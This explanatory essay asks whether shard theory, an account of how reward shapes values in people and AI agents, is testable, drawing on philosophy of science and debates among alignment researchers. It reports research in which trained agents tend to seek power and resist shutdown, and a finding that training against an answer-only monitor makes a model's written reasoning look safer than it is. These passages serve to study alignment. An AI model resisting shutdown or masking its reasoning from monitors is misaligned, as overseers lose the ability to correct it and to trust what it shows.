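# Is shard theory vague or unfalsifiable? The objections, the replies and the tests

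## What does shard theory claim, and what makes a theory testable?

Shard theory is an account of how people, and some AI systems, come to value things. Its main authors, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. They set out the theory in 2022 in a series of posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. They argue that reward builds up many separate influences on an agent's decisions, which they call shards, and that each shard acts only in some situations. Turner thought that many people instead expected an agent that learns from reward to end up pursuing reward itself.

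Critics of shard theory complain that nobody has defined "shard" precisely, that the theory makes few predictions that could fail, and that its defenders can fit it to whatever an agent does. Some doubt that it is a theory at all. Judging these complaints requires some knowledge of how reinforcement learning works and a few ideas from the philosophy of science.

### What reward does to a learner

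Reinforcement learning is training by trial and feedback. An agent is anything that observes its situation and chooses actions. Its actions are followed by a number called the reward, which is high if the designer likes the outcome and low if not. In most current systems, a neural network called the policy network turns observations into actions. The learning algorithm uses the reward to change this network so that some of what the agent just did becomes more likely next time. Because an agent does many things before a reward arrives, a process called credit assignment determines which of the computations behind its behavior the reward strengthens or weakens. A reinforcement event is an occasion on which reward strengthens the computations that led to it.

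*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) illustrates this with a trip for pizza. You take a bite, the taste releases reward in your brain, and credit assignment picks out the thoughts that got you there: that it would be fun to see your friends, that the shop is nearby, that it is time to take out your wallet. Those thoughts become more likely in similar situations. None of them is about reward. If you had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought, and you would have moved a little towards caring about reward for its own sake.

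The algebra makes the same point. REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of the kind that Turner discusses, changes the network after an action by this rule:

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, πθ(a | s) for the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s, R for the reward that followed, and α for the size of the learning step. The ∇ term is the direction to change θ to make a more likely in s, and the reward only multiplies that change.

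Turner predicts that deep reinforcement learning agents (those that learn with neural networks) will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily. Designers tend to treat reward as a score for how good an outcome is, but Turner thinks they should treat it as a cause of changes in the network. An experiment could show that the prediction is false, but that result would not refute the claim about reward, because that claim describes the update rule. Much of the confusion over whether shard theory is testable comes from treating the two claims alike.

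Turner illustrates the forecast with a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations running at that moment, which concern rubbish. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. Pressing it would turn the robot into an agent that presses buttons and leaves rubbish lying about, which is a bad outcome by the standards it has already acquired. The obvious objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, and so should select for agents that want it. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward, such as reaching the goal, or reaching red things if the goal happens to be red. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue it. He also sets aside the textbook theorems that guarantee some algorithms will find the reward-maximizing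 policy, because they assume exploration so thorough that it would kill any real agent.

He hedges these claims. He grants that reward can become an agent's target, and that some people do seem to care about reward for its own sake. In a footnote he guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, though he does not equate pleasure with reward in the brain. He also revised the essay in November 2022, withdrawing his statement that reward in these algorithms reinforces the computations that came before it, because it is not true in general. He wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In September 2023 he limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and learn no model of the environment. He had not yet analysed what happens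 when developers pretrain a language model and then apply reinforcement learning, which has since become the usual method for commercial AI systems. So a single reward-seeking agent would not refute him. A test would have to specify the training method and how often reward-seeking must appear for the forecast to fail.

### The baby and the juice

In *The shard theory of human values*, a September 2022 post, Pope and Turner apply this picture to people. They make three assumptions about the brain. The first is that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts life with roughly random local wiring, so genes do not specify concepts such as "friend" or "death" there. The second is that the brain does self-supervised learning, building a model of the world by predicting what it will experience next. The third is that the brain does reinforcement learning, driven by fairly crude reward circuits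 that genes specify, such as one that responds to the taste of sugar.

Suppose a newborn baby who has never tasted juice flails, gets hold of a juice pouch, and tastes sugar. Reward follows, and credit assignment strengthens whatever crude computations were active. The result at this stage is only a reflex, something like "if a pouch is in the middle of the visual field, reach for it".

Some months later the baby has a rudimentary world model that includes juice within reach but out of sight. The baby happens to turn around, sees the pouch, and the old reflex takes over. Reward follows again, and credit assignment also strengthens the turning around, which occurred while the baby's model placed juice behind it. The influence now responds to where the baby believes the juice is, even when no pouch is in view.

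Once the child can plan, the juice-shard influences plans too. Pope and Turner say that it bids for plans that lead to juice, according to the world model, and perhaps against plans that do not. A bid is a shard's push for or against a plan, and they do not mean that a separate part of the mind collects the bids and picks a winner. Other shards bid for plans that lead to other things, such as company or warmth, and a single coherent plan results. Pope and Turner mostly leave open how the bids combine.

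Pope and Turner think that adult values grow in the same way. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, defines shards as influences on decision-making that reinforcement events form and particular contexts activate. Its example is a friend's smile. Seeing the smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to meet or to tell a joke. The person acquires an influence that favours friendship in the relevant situations.

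The overview essay *Shard Theory* extends this picture to machines. It describes the neocortex (nearly all of the human cortex) as roughly a reinforcement learning agent that gets its observations from the world and its reinforcement events from hardwired circuits deeper in the brain. One can then ask, for both brains and artificial networks, how the values that form depend on the observations and reinforcement events. Shard theory is strictly two theories, since the three assumptions about the brain could be false even if the account of artificial agents is correct.

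### What it takes to test a theory

A damp patch has appeared on a tenant's ceiling, and she thinks a pipe in the flat above is leaking. Her landlord blames rain coming through the roof.

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. "Damp comes and goes" is not falsifiable, because nothing seen on the ceiling could contradict it. The tenant's theory becomes falsifiable once she adds that the patch will grow on days when the neighbours shower and on no others. A risky prediction is one made in advance that could well fail and that the rival theory does not share. Hers qualifies if she makes it before watching the ceiling and the landlord expects growth on wet days instead. Popper's own example of a good prediction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts, was Einstein's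 claim that light bends towards massive bodies, which was highly improbable on the physics of the day and which Arthur Eddington's observations supported in 1919. He thought psychoanalysis failed this standard because it was compatible with any human behaviour. He insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". But he accepted that in practice one contrary observation is never enough to overturn a theory, and that unscientific ideas can be enlightening.

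Suppose the patch now grows while the neighbours are away on holiday. The tenant explains that water must have pooled under the floorboards and seeped through late. She may be right, but she has fitted her explanation to a result she already knew, which philosophers call accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) uses "predictivism" for the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone accommodated it. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) lists Leibniz, Huygens, Peirce and Popper as having held some version of this view. Philosophers still dispute whether it is true, and why. One argument for it uses a case discussed in *State of the field*, a 2013 review of the debate, in which a scientist passes off data she already had as data she predicted. Most people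 regard this as cheating, and it is hard to see what she gains unless predictions carry more weight.

The tenant's forecast also relied on premises that she never stated, such as that the neighbours were at home and that their shower drains through the suspect pipe. These are auxiliary assumptions, extra premises that the theory needs in order to yield a prediction. When the prediction fails, she can blame one of them and keep the theory. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge. Quine observed that if you believe there are brick houses on Elm Street and you see none, you can give up the belief or conclude that you are on the wrong street. Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory required, astronomers questioned the assumption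 that there were only seven planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* relates, there was no satisfactory explanation until Einstein.

Shard theory depends heavily on auxiliary assumptions. To predict what an agent will value, we have to assume which computations were running when the reward came and how the algorithm assigned credit among them, and outsiders can rarely observe either. A failed prediction alone therefore doesn't show whether the theory or one of these assumptions was wrong. Most theories have this problem, which is why the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging them over time.

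Lakatos judged research programmes, which are families of successive theories that share a hard core of assumptions. Scientists protect the core by adjusting a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions when predictions fail. The core by itself often predicts nothing. For example, you can't use Newton's laws to predict what is in tonight's sky without the masses and positions of the planets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), a programme is progressive if its successive versions predict new and surprising facts and some of these turn out to be true, as when Halley's comet came back where and when Newtonian calculation had placed it. It is degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. The tenant's programme, "it's the plumbing", is progressing if her story about pooled water leads her to predict a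 wet joist under the neighbours' bath and a plumber finds one. It is degenerating if each revision only explains away the last surprise. Lakatos allowed programmes time and thought that a degenerating one could recover. Astronomers were right not to abandon Copernicus's system, even though they failed for nearly three centuries to detect the small shifts in the positions of stars that it required.

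### Four separate charges

People who call shard theory vague or unfalsifiable may be making any of four complaints, and answering one can leave the other three unanswered.

Some critics object that shard theory's terms are undefined. "Contextually activated influence on decision-making" covers a reflex, a craving and a lifelong ambition, and the phrase doesn't specify how many neurons make up a shard or where one shard stops and the next begins. A definition would answer this objection if two researchers could use it on the same network and pick out the same shards, and several people have attempted one. Starting with vague terms doesn't necessarily doom a theory. Lakatos's early work on mathematics traces the long argument over a formula stating that, for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is two. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle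 gives four. Mathematicians arrived at a sharper concept of such a solid by arguing over cases like that one, and they didn't need the sharper concept to start.

A missing mechanism is a separate problem from a vague definition. One could define a shard exactly and still not know how competing bids turn into one plan, or why a given situation activates one shard rather than another. A theory with such gaps can still make predictions, just as Newton could calculate orbits without knowing how gravity works.

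A Popperian objection to shard theory is that it makes no risky predictions. The theory implies that an agent's training history shapes what the agent pursues, but almost every rival account implies this too, so confirming it would not favor shard theory over those rivals. Only a prediction made in advance that a named rival would reject can answer the objection. Breaking the theory into definite statements helps, as the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan did in December 2022 with a list of nine theses, but every rival may still accept a definite statement.

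Finally, some critics deny that shard theory is a theory that can be tested, and they can cite sympathetic sources for support. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope on the alignment podcast AXRP (2023), introduced it as "a perspective on AI alignment", and the overview essay describes it as a way of looking at intelligent systems through the lens of machine learning. A perspective can't be refuted, so a defender who accepts this description doesn't have to make risky predictions, but she also can't count a successful experiment as evidence that shard theory is true.

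## Is shard theory a theory, or a way of describing agents?

Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the research group Sentience Institute, read several shard theory posts in 2022 and could not see the big picture. He was used to "theory" meaning a falsifiable generalization of data, not necessarily exact, that an author can state early in a paper as a sentence, list, equation or diagram. His examples included Newton's laws of motion and illusionism, the philosopher Keith Frankish's view that consciousness is an illusion. Anthis concluded that shard theory was not yet a theory in this sense, though Pope and Turner had started to build one.

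### Hunch, question, theory and insight

Anthis thought that people used "shard theory" to mean four things, each leading to the next. The first is a hunch that people's intentions and behavior fit their many values reasonably well, so something similar might work for AI. The second is the question of how the brain manages this and how developers could use the answer. The third is the theory itself, which would answer the part about brains in the form "the brain does A, B and C". The fourth is the insights, which would be lessons for developers in the form "do X, Y and Z".

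Anthis thought Pope and Turner had begun to fill in these blanks. Their three assumptions about the cortex, self-supervised learning and reinforcement learning serve as an A, a B and a C. Turner's argument that reward is not the optimization target serves as an X, and a companion argument that the genome has no direct access to human values serves as a Y.

Sorting the claims this way makes it easier to see which ones evidence could count against. A neuroscientist could refute the assumption about the cortex's initial wiring. It is hard to imagine an experiment that would refute the hunch, because it amounts to "maybe this can work for AI too". Defending the hunch does not answer a critic who attacks the assumption.

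One LessWrong commenter thought the question was faulty because it assumes that brains act in line with their values. He said that values conflict. People with addictions take drugs they do not want to take, and he was writing a comment when he could have been earning money. He suspected that coherent values are a story people tell themselves afterwards. Anthis replied that alignment with one's values can't require satisfying all of them, since that is almost always impossible. Turner proposed dropping the word "values" and asking how the genome, in a setting such as modern Western culture, reliably produces influences that push a person to help family and friends. He pointed out that this question certainly has an answer, but that doesn't show that shard theory supplies it.

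### Does the word "shard" do any work?

Anthis came to think that shards were less central to the theory than its name suggests. He found that *The shard theory of human values* would lose very little if one replaced "shard" with "value" in the dictionary sense, and that the posts on reward and on the genome did not use the word at all. He wondered whether "Brain-Inspired Alignment" would be a clearer label until a central concept emerged. When Daniel Filan introduced Pope on AXRP in 2023, he described shard theory by its focus on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime, which fits that label well.

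The juice story from that post still makes sense if "value" replaces "shard". "The juice-shard bids for plans that lead to juice" becomes "the child values juice and leans towards plans that lead to it". But the dictionary sense of "value" leaves out when a value operates. We expect someone who values honesty to value it everywhere, and we treat lapses as weakness. A shard acts only in some situations, so an agent may pursue one thing in the kitchen and another in the garden without any lapse. The word "shard" therefore matters little in an account of where values come from, but matters more in a forecast of what an agent will do somewhere new.

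Turner suggested the name "shard" to Pope when he realized that human values are influences on decisions, activated by particular contexts. He borrowed it from an essay by the alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that contains the phrase "shard of desire". He also wrote that the name fits because crystals grow, as an influence does with repeated reward, and because a shard is a piece of a whole. He expected shards to strengthen themselves, because a banana-shard leads to eating bananas, which brings more reward and strengthens the shard further. This claim about learning could be false, for instance if early preferences usually faded as training went on. But Turner offered it as an advantage of the name, and didn't say how strong the effect should be or how quickly it should appear.

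### A language for stating theories

Anthis thought that Pope and Turner were mostly developing a language in which someone could later state a shard theory. He compared their work to two notations for cause and effect. In the statistician Donald Rubin's potential outcomes notation, each patient with a headache has two numbers: how long it would last with aspirin, Y(1), and how long without, Y(0). The effect of the aspirin is Y(1) − Y(0), although nobody can observe both numbers for the same headache. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws causes and effects as points connected by arrows, with no loops. Arrows from stress to both headaches and taking aspirin show why comparing people who take aspirin with people who don't is misleading.

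No trial could refute either notation, and neither implies that aspirin works. They let a researcher write down exactly what "aspirin works" means and then test it. Anthis noted that Pope and Turner also used the words "paradigm" and "frame", which he thought described their work so far better than "theory" did. He saw Turner's dispute over reward with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, in the same way. Readers thought the two were making opposing claims, but to Anthis they seemed to be looking for the most useful definitions of "reward" and "optimization", with some loose argument and misunderstanding between them.

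The comparison is a little generous to shard theory. Potential outcomes come with rules, so two statisticians who agree about a trial will write down the same quantity, but shard theory has no such rules. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, a post by someone who finds the theory promising, opens with the complaint that its concepts can't be given numbers, which makes any particular explanation hard to prove wrong. Still, Pope and Turner offered more than a language. They made some claims that could turn out false, such as their assumption about the cortex's wiring and Turner's forecast about whether agents come to value reward. Neither of these mentions shards, which gives some support to Anthis's suspicion about the word.

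Turner largely agreed with Anthis. He wrote that calling the present version "shard theory" may have been a mistake, and that he and Pope had not reached the stage of precise predictions, though he did claim some informal ones. In his example, reinforcement learning trains an agent to solve mazes in which it starts on the left and the exit, perhaps colored red, is always somewhere in the right half. Turner thought the agent might learn one component that pushes it right and another that pushes it towards red things, rather than the single goal one might expect, reaching the exit of any maze. It would competently go right when nothing red was in sight and go to red squares when they were visible.

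This prediction has content because it conflicts with the idea of one goal that is active everywhere, but it is loose. Turner was firm that the agent would not be running only a general search for the exit. However, he said only that it "may" have the two components, and gave no figure for how often agents should turn out this way. He later made sharper forecasts before his team examined a real maze-solving network.

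### Two theories and the lessons from them

Part of the confusion came from loose use of the name, which Pope and Turner had tried to prevent. In *The shard theory of human values*, they reserved that title for their account of how people come to value things. They used "shard paradigm" or "shard frame" for the practice of analyzing how values form in deep learning and working out their properties. They wanted to call what people learn from either one "insights from shard theory", and disliked hearing those insights called shard theory.

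Anthis took this to mean that nothing about AI alignment counted as shard theory, and he expected the rule to confuse people because alignment was so central to the project. Turner said that he had not meant that. He used subscripts to distinguish two shard theories, one of human values and one of AI, and he placed insights about alignment in the second. He counted the essay on reward as such an insight, and said it did not necessarily predict anything about separate contextual influences inside networks trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Anthis asked which theory people meant when they left off the subscript. Turner answered that, "unfortunately", it depends. If he told colleagues that he was working on shard theory that day, they would understand the theory of AI, but if he said that shard theory predicts some human behavior, he would mean the theory of human values.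 He admitted that this was still somewhat ambiguous.

The ambiguity makes it hard to say what any result shows. An experiment that confirmed Turner's view of reward would not show that networks contain shards, because a network could have a single goal other than reward. People who report a success or failure for shard theory need to say which of these claims they mean, but in casual discussion they seldom do.

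### Ngo's criticism and Turner's answer

In March 2024 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has written about how values develop, complained that shard theory kept coming up in conversation although "it's not a theory, or even a hypothesis". He thought its literal content was little more than a restatement of what machine learning researchers, especially sceptics of deep learning, already assume, that a neural network is just a set of heuristics, or rules of thumb such as "if there is cheese to the left, go left".

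Ngo also thought that shard theorists had neglected the best question their idea raises, which is how heuristics give rise to agents that pursue goals rationally. He wanted an account in which heuristics combine into subagents (parts of a mind that behave like agents themselves), which then combine into larger and increasingly goal-directed ones. He cited Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* as an old version of the idea. His own example was ordinary concern for other people, which in some people grows into a utilitarianism that judges every act by its consequences. Pope and Turner had written that shards are just collections of smaller subshards, which sounds like the bottom of such a hierarchy. But they had also written that shards are not full subagents, and that most optimize only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does. Ngo thought they were so keen to refute the picture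 of a mind as an expected-utility maximizer that they overlooked how something close to one might develop. Such a maximizer picks actions by their average value under one consistent ranking of outcomes.

Turner answered both complaints. He had always taken "assume heuristics" to mean an ensemble of shallow statistical functions, whereas he meant heuristics that chain together and interlock, so that intelligence gradually builds up out of them. He said that shard theory was very much concerned with how shards form during development. He also said that he had written once in some detail about how agents arise, and had discussed the less closely related question of how an agent might converge on a utility function, for example in a post about training an AI to value diamonds. In reply to another commenter, he accepted that a substantial gap remained between simple shards and ones that plan.

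The first of these answers adds a testable claim. On the shallow reading of heuristics, the baby's reflex of reaching for a juice pouch and its habit of turning round to find one are separate, so deleting the reflex would leave the habit unchanged. On Turner's reading, the habit grew out of the reflex and relies on it, so a baby without the reflex would turn round but not reach for the pouch. Researchers can't run this test on a baby, but they can disable parts of an artificial network and see which skills fail together. They can also save copies of the network during training to see which skills came first, or withhold the early rewards and see whether the later skill still forms.

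Turner did not propose any of these tests in his reply or say which dependencies or what order of development would count against his view. On almost any account, including Ngo's, simple skills usually come before complicated ones. Turner's answer distinguishes shard theory from the sceptics' picture of shallow functions, but not from the hierarchy that Ngo preferred. Distinguishing it from that hierarchy would require a specific forecast about a specific network.

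Another LessWrong commenter judged most of the claims in *The shard theory of human values* true or approximately true, but said that almost none of the true ones were new. He credited the authors with coining catchy names and getting some people at AI companies to think about the mathematical structure of human values. Unoriginal claims can still be testable, but they give no reason to prefer shard theory to the older work that already contained them.

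### Why Turner turned to experiments

Turner told Ngo that he could have written more, but that he got stuck and burned out before getting past the introductory material. He felt that he was failing to get his intuitions across, and he felt "gaslit" when people who did not seem to understand his ideas told him that everyone already knew them, or that they had invented them long ago. Theoretical progress also came to seem less important, especially as he had not yet confirmed one of his basic suspicions, that real systems develop several shards for different situations. He decided to "just get results empirically", and he thought that the maze experiments had since supplied evidence for the suspicion.

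Turner gave much the same account in a retrospective he published on his website in October 2024. He wrote that he had switched to empirical work at the end of 2022 because AI was moving quickly and he wanted to make a concrete difference. He was also tired of arguing on LessWrong, and Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had persuaded him that arguing on the internet achieved little. As Turner remembered it, Critch advised him to do something that other people didn't know how to do, so that when they asked how he had done it, he could tell them about shard theory.

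Most of these reasons concern Turner's patience and his readers, and they count neither for nor against the theory. The unconfirmed suspicion does bear on it, because if networks don't form several context-dependent goals, there is no point in a detailed theory of how such goals negotiate. It therefore made sense to check for such goals first. In another exchange, Turner said that he put little value on further theoretical work, even on shard theory, which he rated above other kinds of theory, and that he would rather concentrate on experiments. The critic he was answering objected that this is wise only after picking a good general direction, and that shard theorists did not seem to have engaged with basic objections to theirs.

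In the retrospective, Turner still considered shard theory broadly correct, but said that he and Pope had never got far into its interesting aspects because they had underestimated how much work it would take to explain the first intuitions. He wished he had stated his claims as neat propositions, which are easier to criticize, and had called the whole thing the "shard frame". It is a little odd to call it both a frame and broadly correct, since a frame can be useful or useless but not correct. In his summary, a policy network's decisions depend on intermediate concepts that it computes, such as whether a sentence is about cars. Influences on its decisions specialize according to those concepts, and its behavior comes from the ensemble of these influences.

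This is clearer than most of what came before it, but Turner left open how the shards in the ensemble combine, and his main illustration is not a risky prediction. He reasoned that you mostly learned to care for your friend Bill when you could see him, so your Bill-shard should fire more strongly when he is in front of you. People do care more about those they can see, but that was well known before 2022 and has many other explanations.

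A commenter had made the same demand for precision when discussing Turner's maze forecasts. The commenter told him that it is hard to know whether an informal claim is right, and that it was a bad sign that someone outside his team had written the clearest summary of shard theory. Turner agreed that the theory needed more precision, but answered that only the hypothesis was informal and that his predictions about the maze network were definite enough for anyone to grade. That is a fair defence of the predictions, but he said he had reached them through "somewhat illegible intuitions". Another researcher could not have derived the same forecasts from a careful reading of the posts, so their success or failure reflects on Turner's judgement at least as much as on shard theory.

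### What became of the programme

Team Shard began in 2022 as a group within MATS, a mentoring programme for people entering alignment research. The 2022 *Team Shard Status Report* gives its subject as how reinforcement schedules, the patterns of what training rewards and when, relate to the values that reinforcement learning agents learn. The overview essay *Shard Theory* set the same aim for what it called a research program, and promised several predictions about both AI models and people.

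The group still uses the name, but its research has changed subject. *Apply for Alignment Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud*, which invited applications for the summer of 2026, lists what students had produced under Turner and Cloud, a former student who now leads the group with him. The list includes work on steering vectors, which change a language model's behavior by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity while it runs; a way to control which parts of a network learn from which training examples; and a method for removing a capability from a model so that it is hard to train back in. None of these papers set out to map reward schedules to values.

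The remaining item on the list comes closest to the original aim. It shows that training a model against a monitor that sees only its final answers can also make its written reasoning look safer than it should. One reason is that safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also strengthens the reasoning. Pope and Turner wrote about this sort of credit assignment in 2022, but the result does not depend on shards existing.

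On the MATS page *Team Shard*, the mentors credit shard theory with helping to "unlock" a range of empirical insights, including steering vectors. The history partly supports them. Turner found his first steering vector in a maze network while he was looking for separate goals inside it. When he subtracted the numbers associated with cheese, the simulated mouse ignored the cheese and went to the right-hand side of the maze. But a theory can inspire a good technique without being true. Steering vectors work on language models whether or not those models have shards, so people who reject shard theory can use them without contradiction. By Lakatos's test, the technique would count in the programme's favour if shard theory had predicted some fact about steering that rival accounts ruled out.

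The mentors, including Turner, still present the theory as unfinished. They write that the time seems ripe for a firmer mathematical footing, and they invite theory-minded applicants to help formalize it. In 2024, Turner said that a formal shard theory was possible and that he hoped to supervise the work. He has left Google DeepMind, and MATS now lists him as an independent researcher working on training models to respond the same way when irrelevant details of the prompt change. Pope does not appear to have made any public statement about the programme in 2025 or 2026. *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* (Jacob Drori, 2025) proposes a concrete formalization, which would group the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a network and count each group as a shard. Drori had not tried it, and suggested that maybe someone should.

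## Is a shard defined well enough to be identified?

In *The shard theory of human values*, Pope and Turner define a value as any contextually activated influence on decision-making, and they accept that the urge to eat a donut then counts as one. They say a shard consists of "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". A baby's juice-shard is therefore all the computations in its decision-making that came from earlier tastes of juice.

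This definition sets one condition on what a computation does now, which is to act in some situations and not others, and another on its past, which is that reinforcement produced it. The second condition has odd results. If a laboratory trains one network by reward to find cheese in mazes, and then trains a second network to copy the first one's moves, the copy may end up with much the same machinery. Strictly, though, it has no shards, because no reinforcement event produced that machinery. Pope and Turner might accept this, since they set out to explain what reward does to a learner. But a researcher would need a network's training history, as well as the finished network, to tell whether it contains shards.

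The summary from CHAI keeps the requirement about past reinforcement. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry on shard theory, by Udell, Noosphere89 and others, calls shards "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations in neural networks". It mentions reinforcement only afterwards, as something that makes a shard more likely to activate again. Almost anything fits the quoted wording. For example, a common kind of artificial neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, so it is active only in some contexts. If it affects the network's behavior at all, that single neuron counts as a shard.

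Lawrence Chan, who posts as LawrenceC, went through the theory thesis by thesis in December 2022. He found no "super precise definition of a shard" and no procedure for identifying an agent's shards from a description of the agent. He wrote that he would not know how to identify shards in a neural network, or even in himself, and that he was not convinced they were the right level of analysis. He asked for a formalism, even a toy one. He also thought it should be possible to find shards in small reinforcement learning agents, though a commenter wondered whether anyone could yet interpret networks well enough to do that.

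In 2022 shard theory had no procedure that different people could use to identify the same shards, and this matters more than its lack of a precise definition. Geneticists mapped genes along chromosomes for decades before anyone knew what a gene was made of, because different people could run the same breeding experiment and get the same map.

The difference between shards and subagents was also unclear. Chan had taken subagents to pursue their goals more or less rationally, unlike shards. Kaj Sotala, who had written a series of posts about subagents in people, replied that the subagents in his model could lie dormant most of the time and sent competing bids to a selection mechanism. Some were merely "habitual", repeating strategies that had worked before. Chan conceded that he would have classed Sotala's model as closer to shard theory than to the subagent models he usually thought about.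 Sotala added that "subagent" might not be a natural category either, and that the distinction depends on where one draws the lines.

*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022), an essay on the AI researcher Beren Millidge's website, offers a more modest reading, in which shards are cached behaviors. Policy-gradient training stores ready-made responses, much as someone who has driven the same route for years no longer consults a map. But Millidge had also been puzzled about why behavior should split into pieces. A network could in principle cache a single undivided set of responses to every situation, and Pope and Turner assume in their definition that the pieces exist.

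### One mouse, three descriptions

A simulated mouse heads for the top-right corner of its maze unless there is cheese within five squares, in which case it goes for the cheese. Reaching the cheese ends the game, so the mouse can't have both.

We could describe the mouse with a single rule: if cheese is within five squares, go to it; otherwise, go to the corner.

We could also describe it with two shards. A corner-shard always pushes towards the corner with strength 1. A cheese-shard pushes towards the cheese with strength 2 when cheese is within five squares, and otherwise does nothing. The mouse follows the stronger push.

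Or we could give it one utility function, which scores all its options on a single scale, and have it take the best. The corner is worth 3, and cheese d squares away is worth 10 × 0.8^d. It then prefers cheese five squares away, worth about 3.3, to the corner, but prefers the corner to cheese six squares away, worth about 2.6.

All three descriptions send the mouse along the same path in every maze, so watching it will never tell us which is right.

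Watching can rule out particular versions, though. Economists and computer scientists usually assume that an agent marks down every future reward by the same fraction per step, so a distant corner should lose value just as distant cheese does. Suppose that the mouse is d squares from cheese worth C and D squares from a corner worth K, and that each step multiplies value by γ, a number below 1. It prefers the cheese when

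γ^d · C > γ^D · K, which works out as d < D + c,

where c is a fixed number that depends on C, K and γ. Each extra square between the mouse and the corner therefore extends the range of the cheese by one square. A mouse that turns aside for cheese five squares away when the corner is 20 squares off should turn aside at 15 squares when the corner is 30 off. If its range stays at five, this utility function is wrong.

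A defender of utility functions can then return to the version in which the corner has a fixed value, which fits perfectly. That function is strange because the mouse's ranking of cheese and corner changes with where it is standing, and many readers will find the two shards simpler. Turner's team made this argument about a real maze-solving network. They thought shards might be a more compact way to state "an otherwise very gerrymandered-sounding utility function". They also sketched a simple utility function that might fit the network's behavior. They doubted it would hold up, but wrote that such models deserved a fair shot. Simplicity is a good reason to prefer a description, but it doesn't show what is inside the network.

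A researcher has to intervene to find that out. Suppose she has located the part of the network that draws the mouse to cheese and the part that draws it to the corner, and can switch off either one.

| Description | Cheese 3 squares away, cheese part off | Cheese 12 squares away, corner part off |
|---|---|---|
| One rule | Mouse has no aim | Mouse has no aim |
| Two shards | Mouse goes to the corner | Mouse has no aim |
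| One utility function | Mouse goes to the corner | Mouse goes to the cheese |

If the network follows a single rule, it does not steer toward the corner while cheese is near, so nothing takes over when she removes the cheese part. If it has two shards, the corner-shard was already steering it toward the corner, and removing the cheese part leaves that influence unopposed. If it has a utility function, cheese 12 squares away was always worth about 0.7, which is the higher value once the corner is worth nothing.

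In a real network, a cheese-shard might fade gradually with distance instead of switching off at six squares. The mouse would then go for the distant cheese in the second test, as it does with the utility function. The two sides would still disagree about how weak an influence must be to count as inactive, and the phrase "contextually activated" doesn't settle that. The researcher also had to find the two parts before she could switch them off, and Chan said that a procedure for finding them was missing.

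### Informal hypotheses and gradable predictions

Turner has defended working without a formalism, most directly in an argument over whether trained agents will resist being shut down. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, 2023) studies how training affects an agent's incentives to seek power, and a version on the Alignment Forum explains the reasoning step by step.

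They assume that a trained agent learns a goal drawn at random from the "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. In a game where the coin always lies at the end of the level, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both belong to the set. Suppose the agent then faces a situation unlike anything in training, where it can either shut down or carry on. Training doesn't constrain the rewards that goals in the set assign in this situation. If a goal makes shutting down the best choice, we can swap the value of being shut down with the value of a state that the agent could visit repeatedly. The new goal is still in the set, and if the agent cares enough about the future, carrying on is now the best choice because the agent can collect that value again and again. With n such states to swap, at least n out of every n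 + 1 goals favor carrying on, so nine states give at least 90 per cent.

Turner objected that the argument rests on an unrealistic picture of what networks learn. The post's author (evidently Krakovna, since the post thanks "Janos" for improving its proofs) replied that she knew what kind of object a utility function was, but not what kind of object a shard was. She asked whether it was a policy, a utility function restricted to some context, or something else. Turner answered that he was not proposing an alternative formalism and did not have a better one, and that it is better to be informal and right than formal and wrong.

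Someone, apparently Krakovna again, objected to this that informal claims are hard to check. Turner replied that his predictions could still be graded. He offered the prediction that a maze-solving network would tend to go to the five-by-five region at the top right, where the cheese had always been during training, and would search for cheese once it got there. Krakovna also complained, more specifically, that Turner had used "motivations" without defining it, and that nothing she had read so far seemed to rule out that shards were subagents with utility functions that switch on in certain contexts.

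Turner made a good objection to the formal alternative. Very few of the reward functions compatible with training favor the top-right region in new mazes, and one of them might reward only the bottom-left square. The hypothesis that the network had learned a random member of the set therefore assigned almost no probability to what the network did. Krakovna accepted that the set doesn't predict behavior in general, and claimed only that it predicts a tendency to seek power.

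The exchange supports her case as well. Turner could identify the faulty step because Krakovna and Kramar had written it down as an assumption. No critic could do the same for the intuitions behind his maze forecast. The forecast also covered only where the network would go, and all three descriptions in the mouse and cheese example would score the same on a forecast like that.

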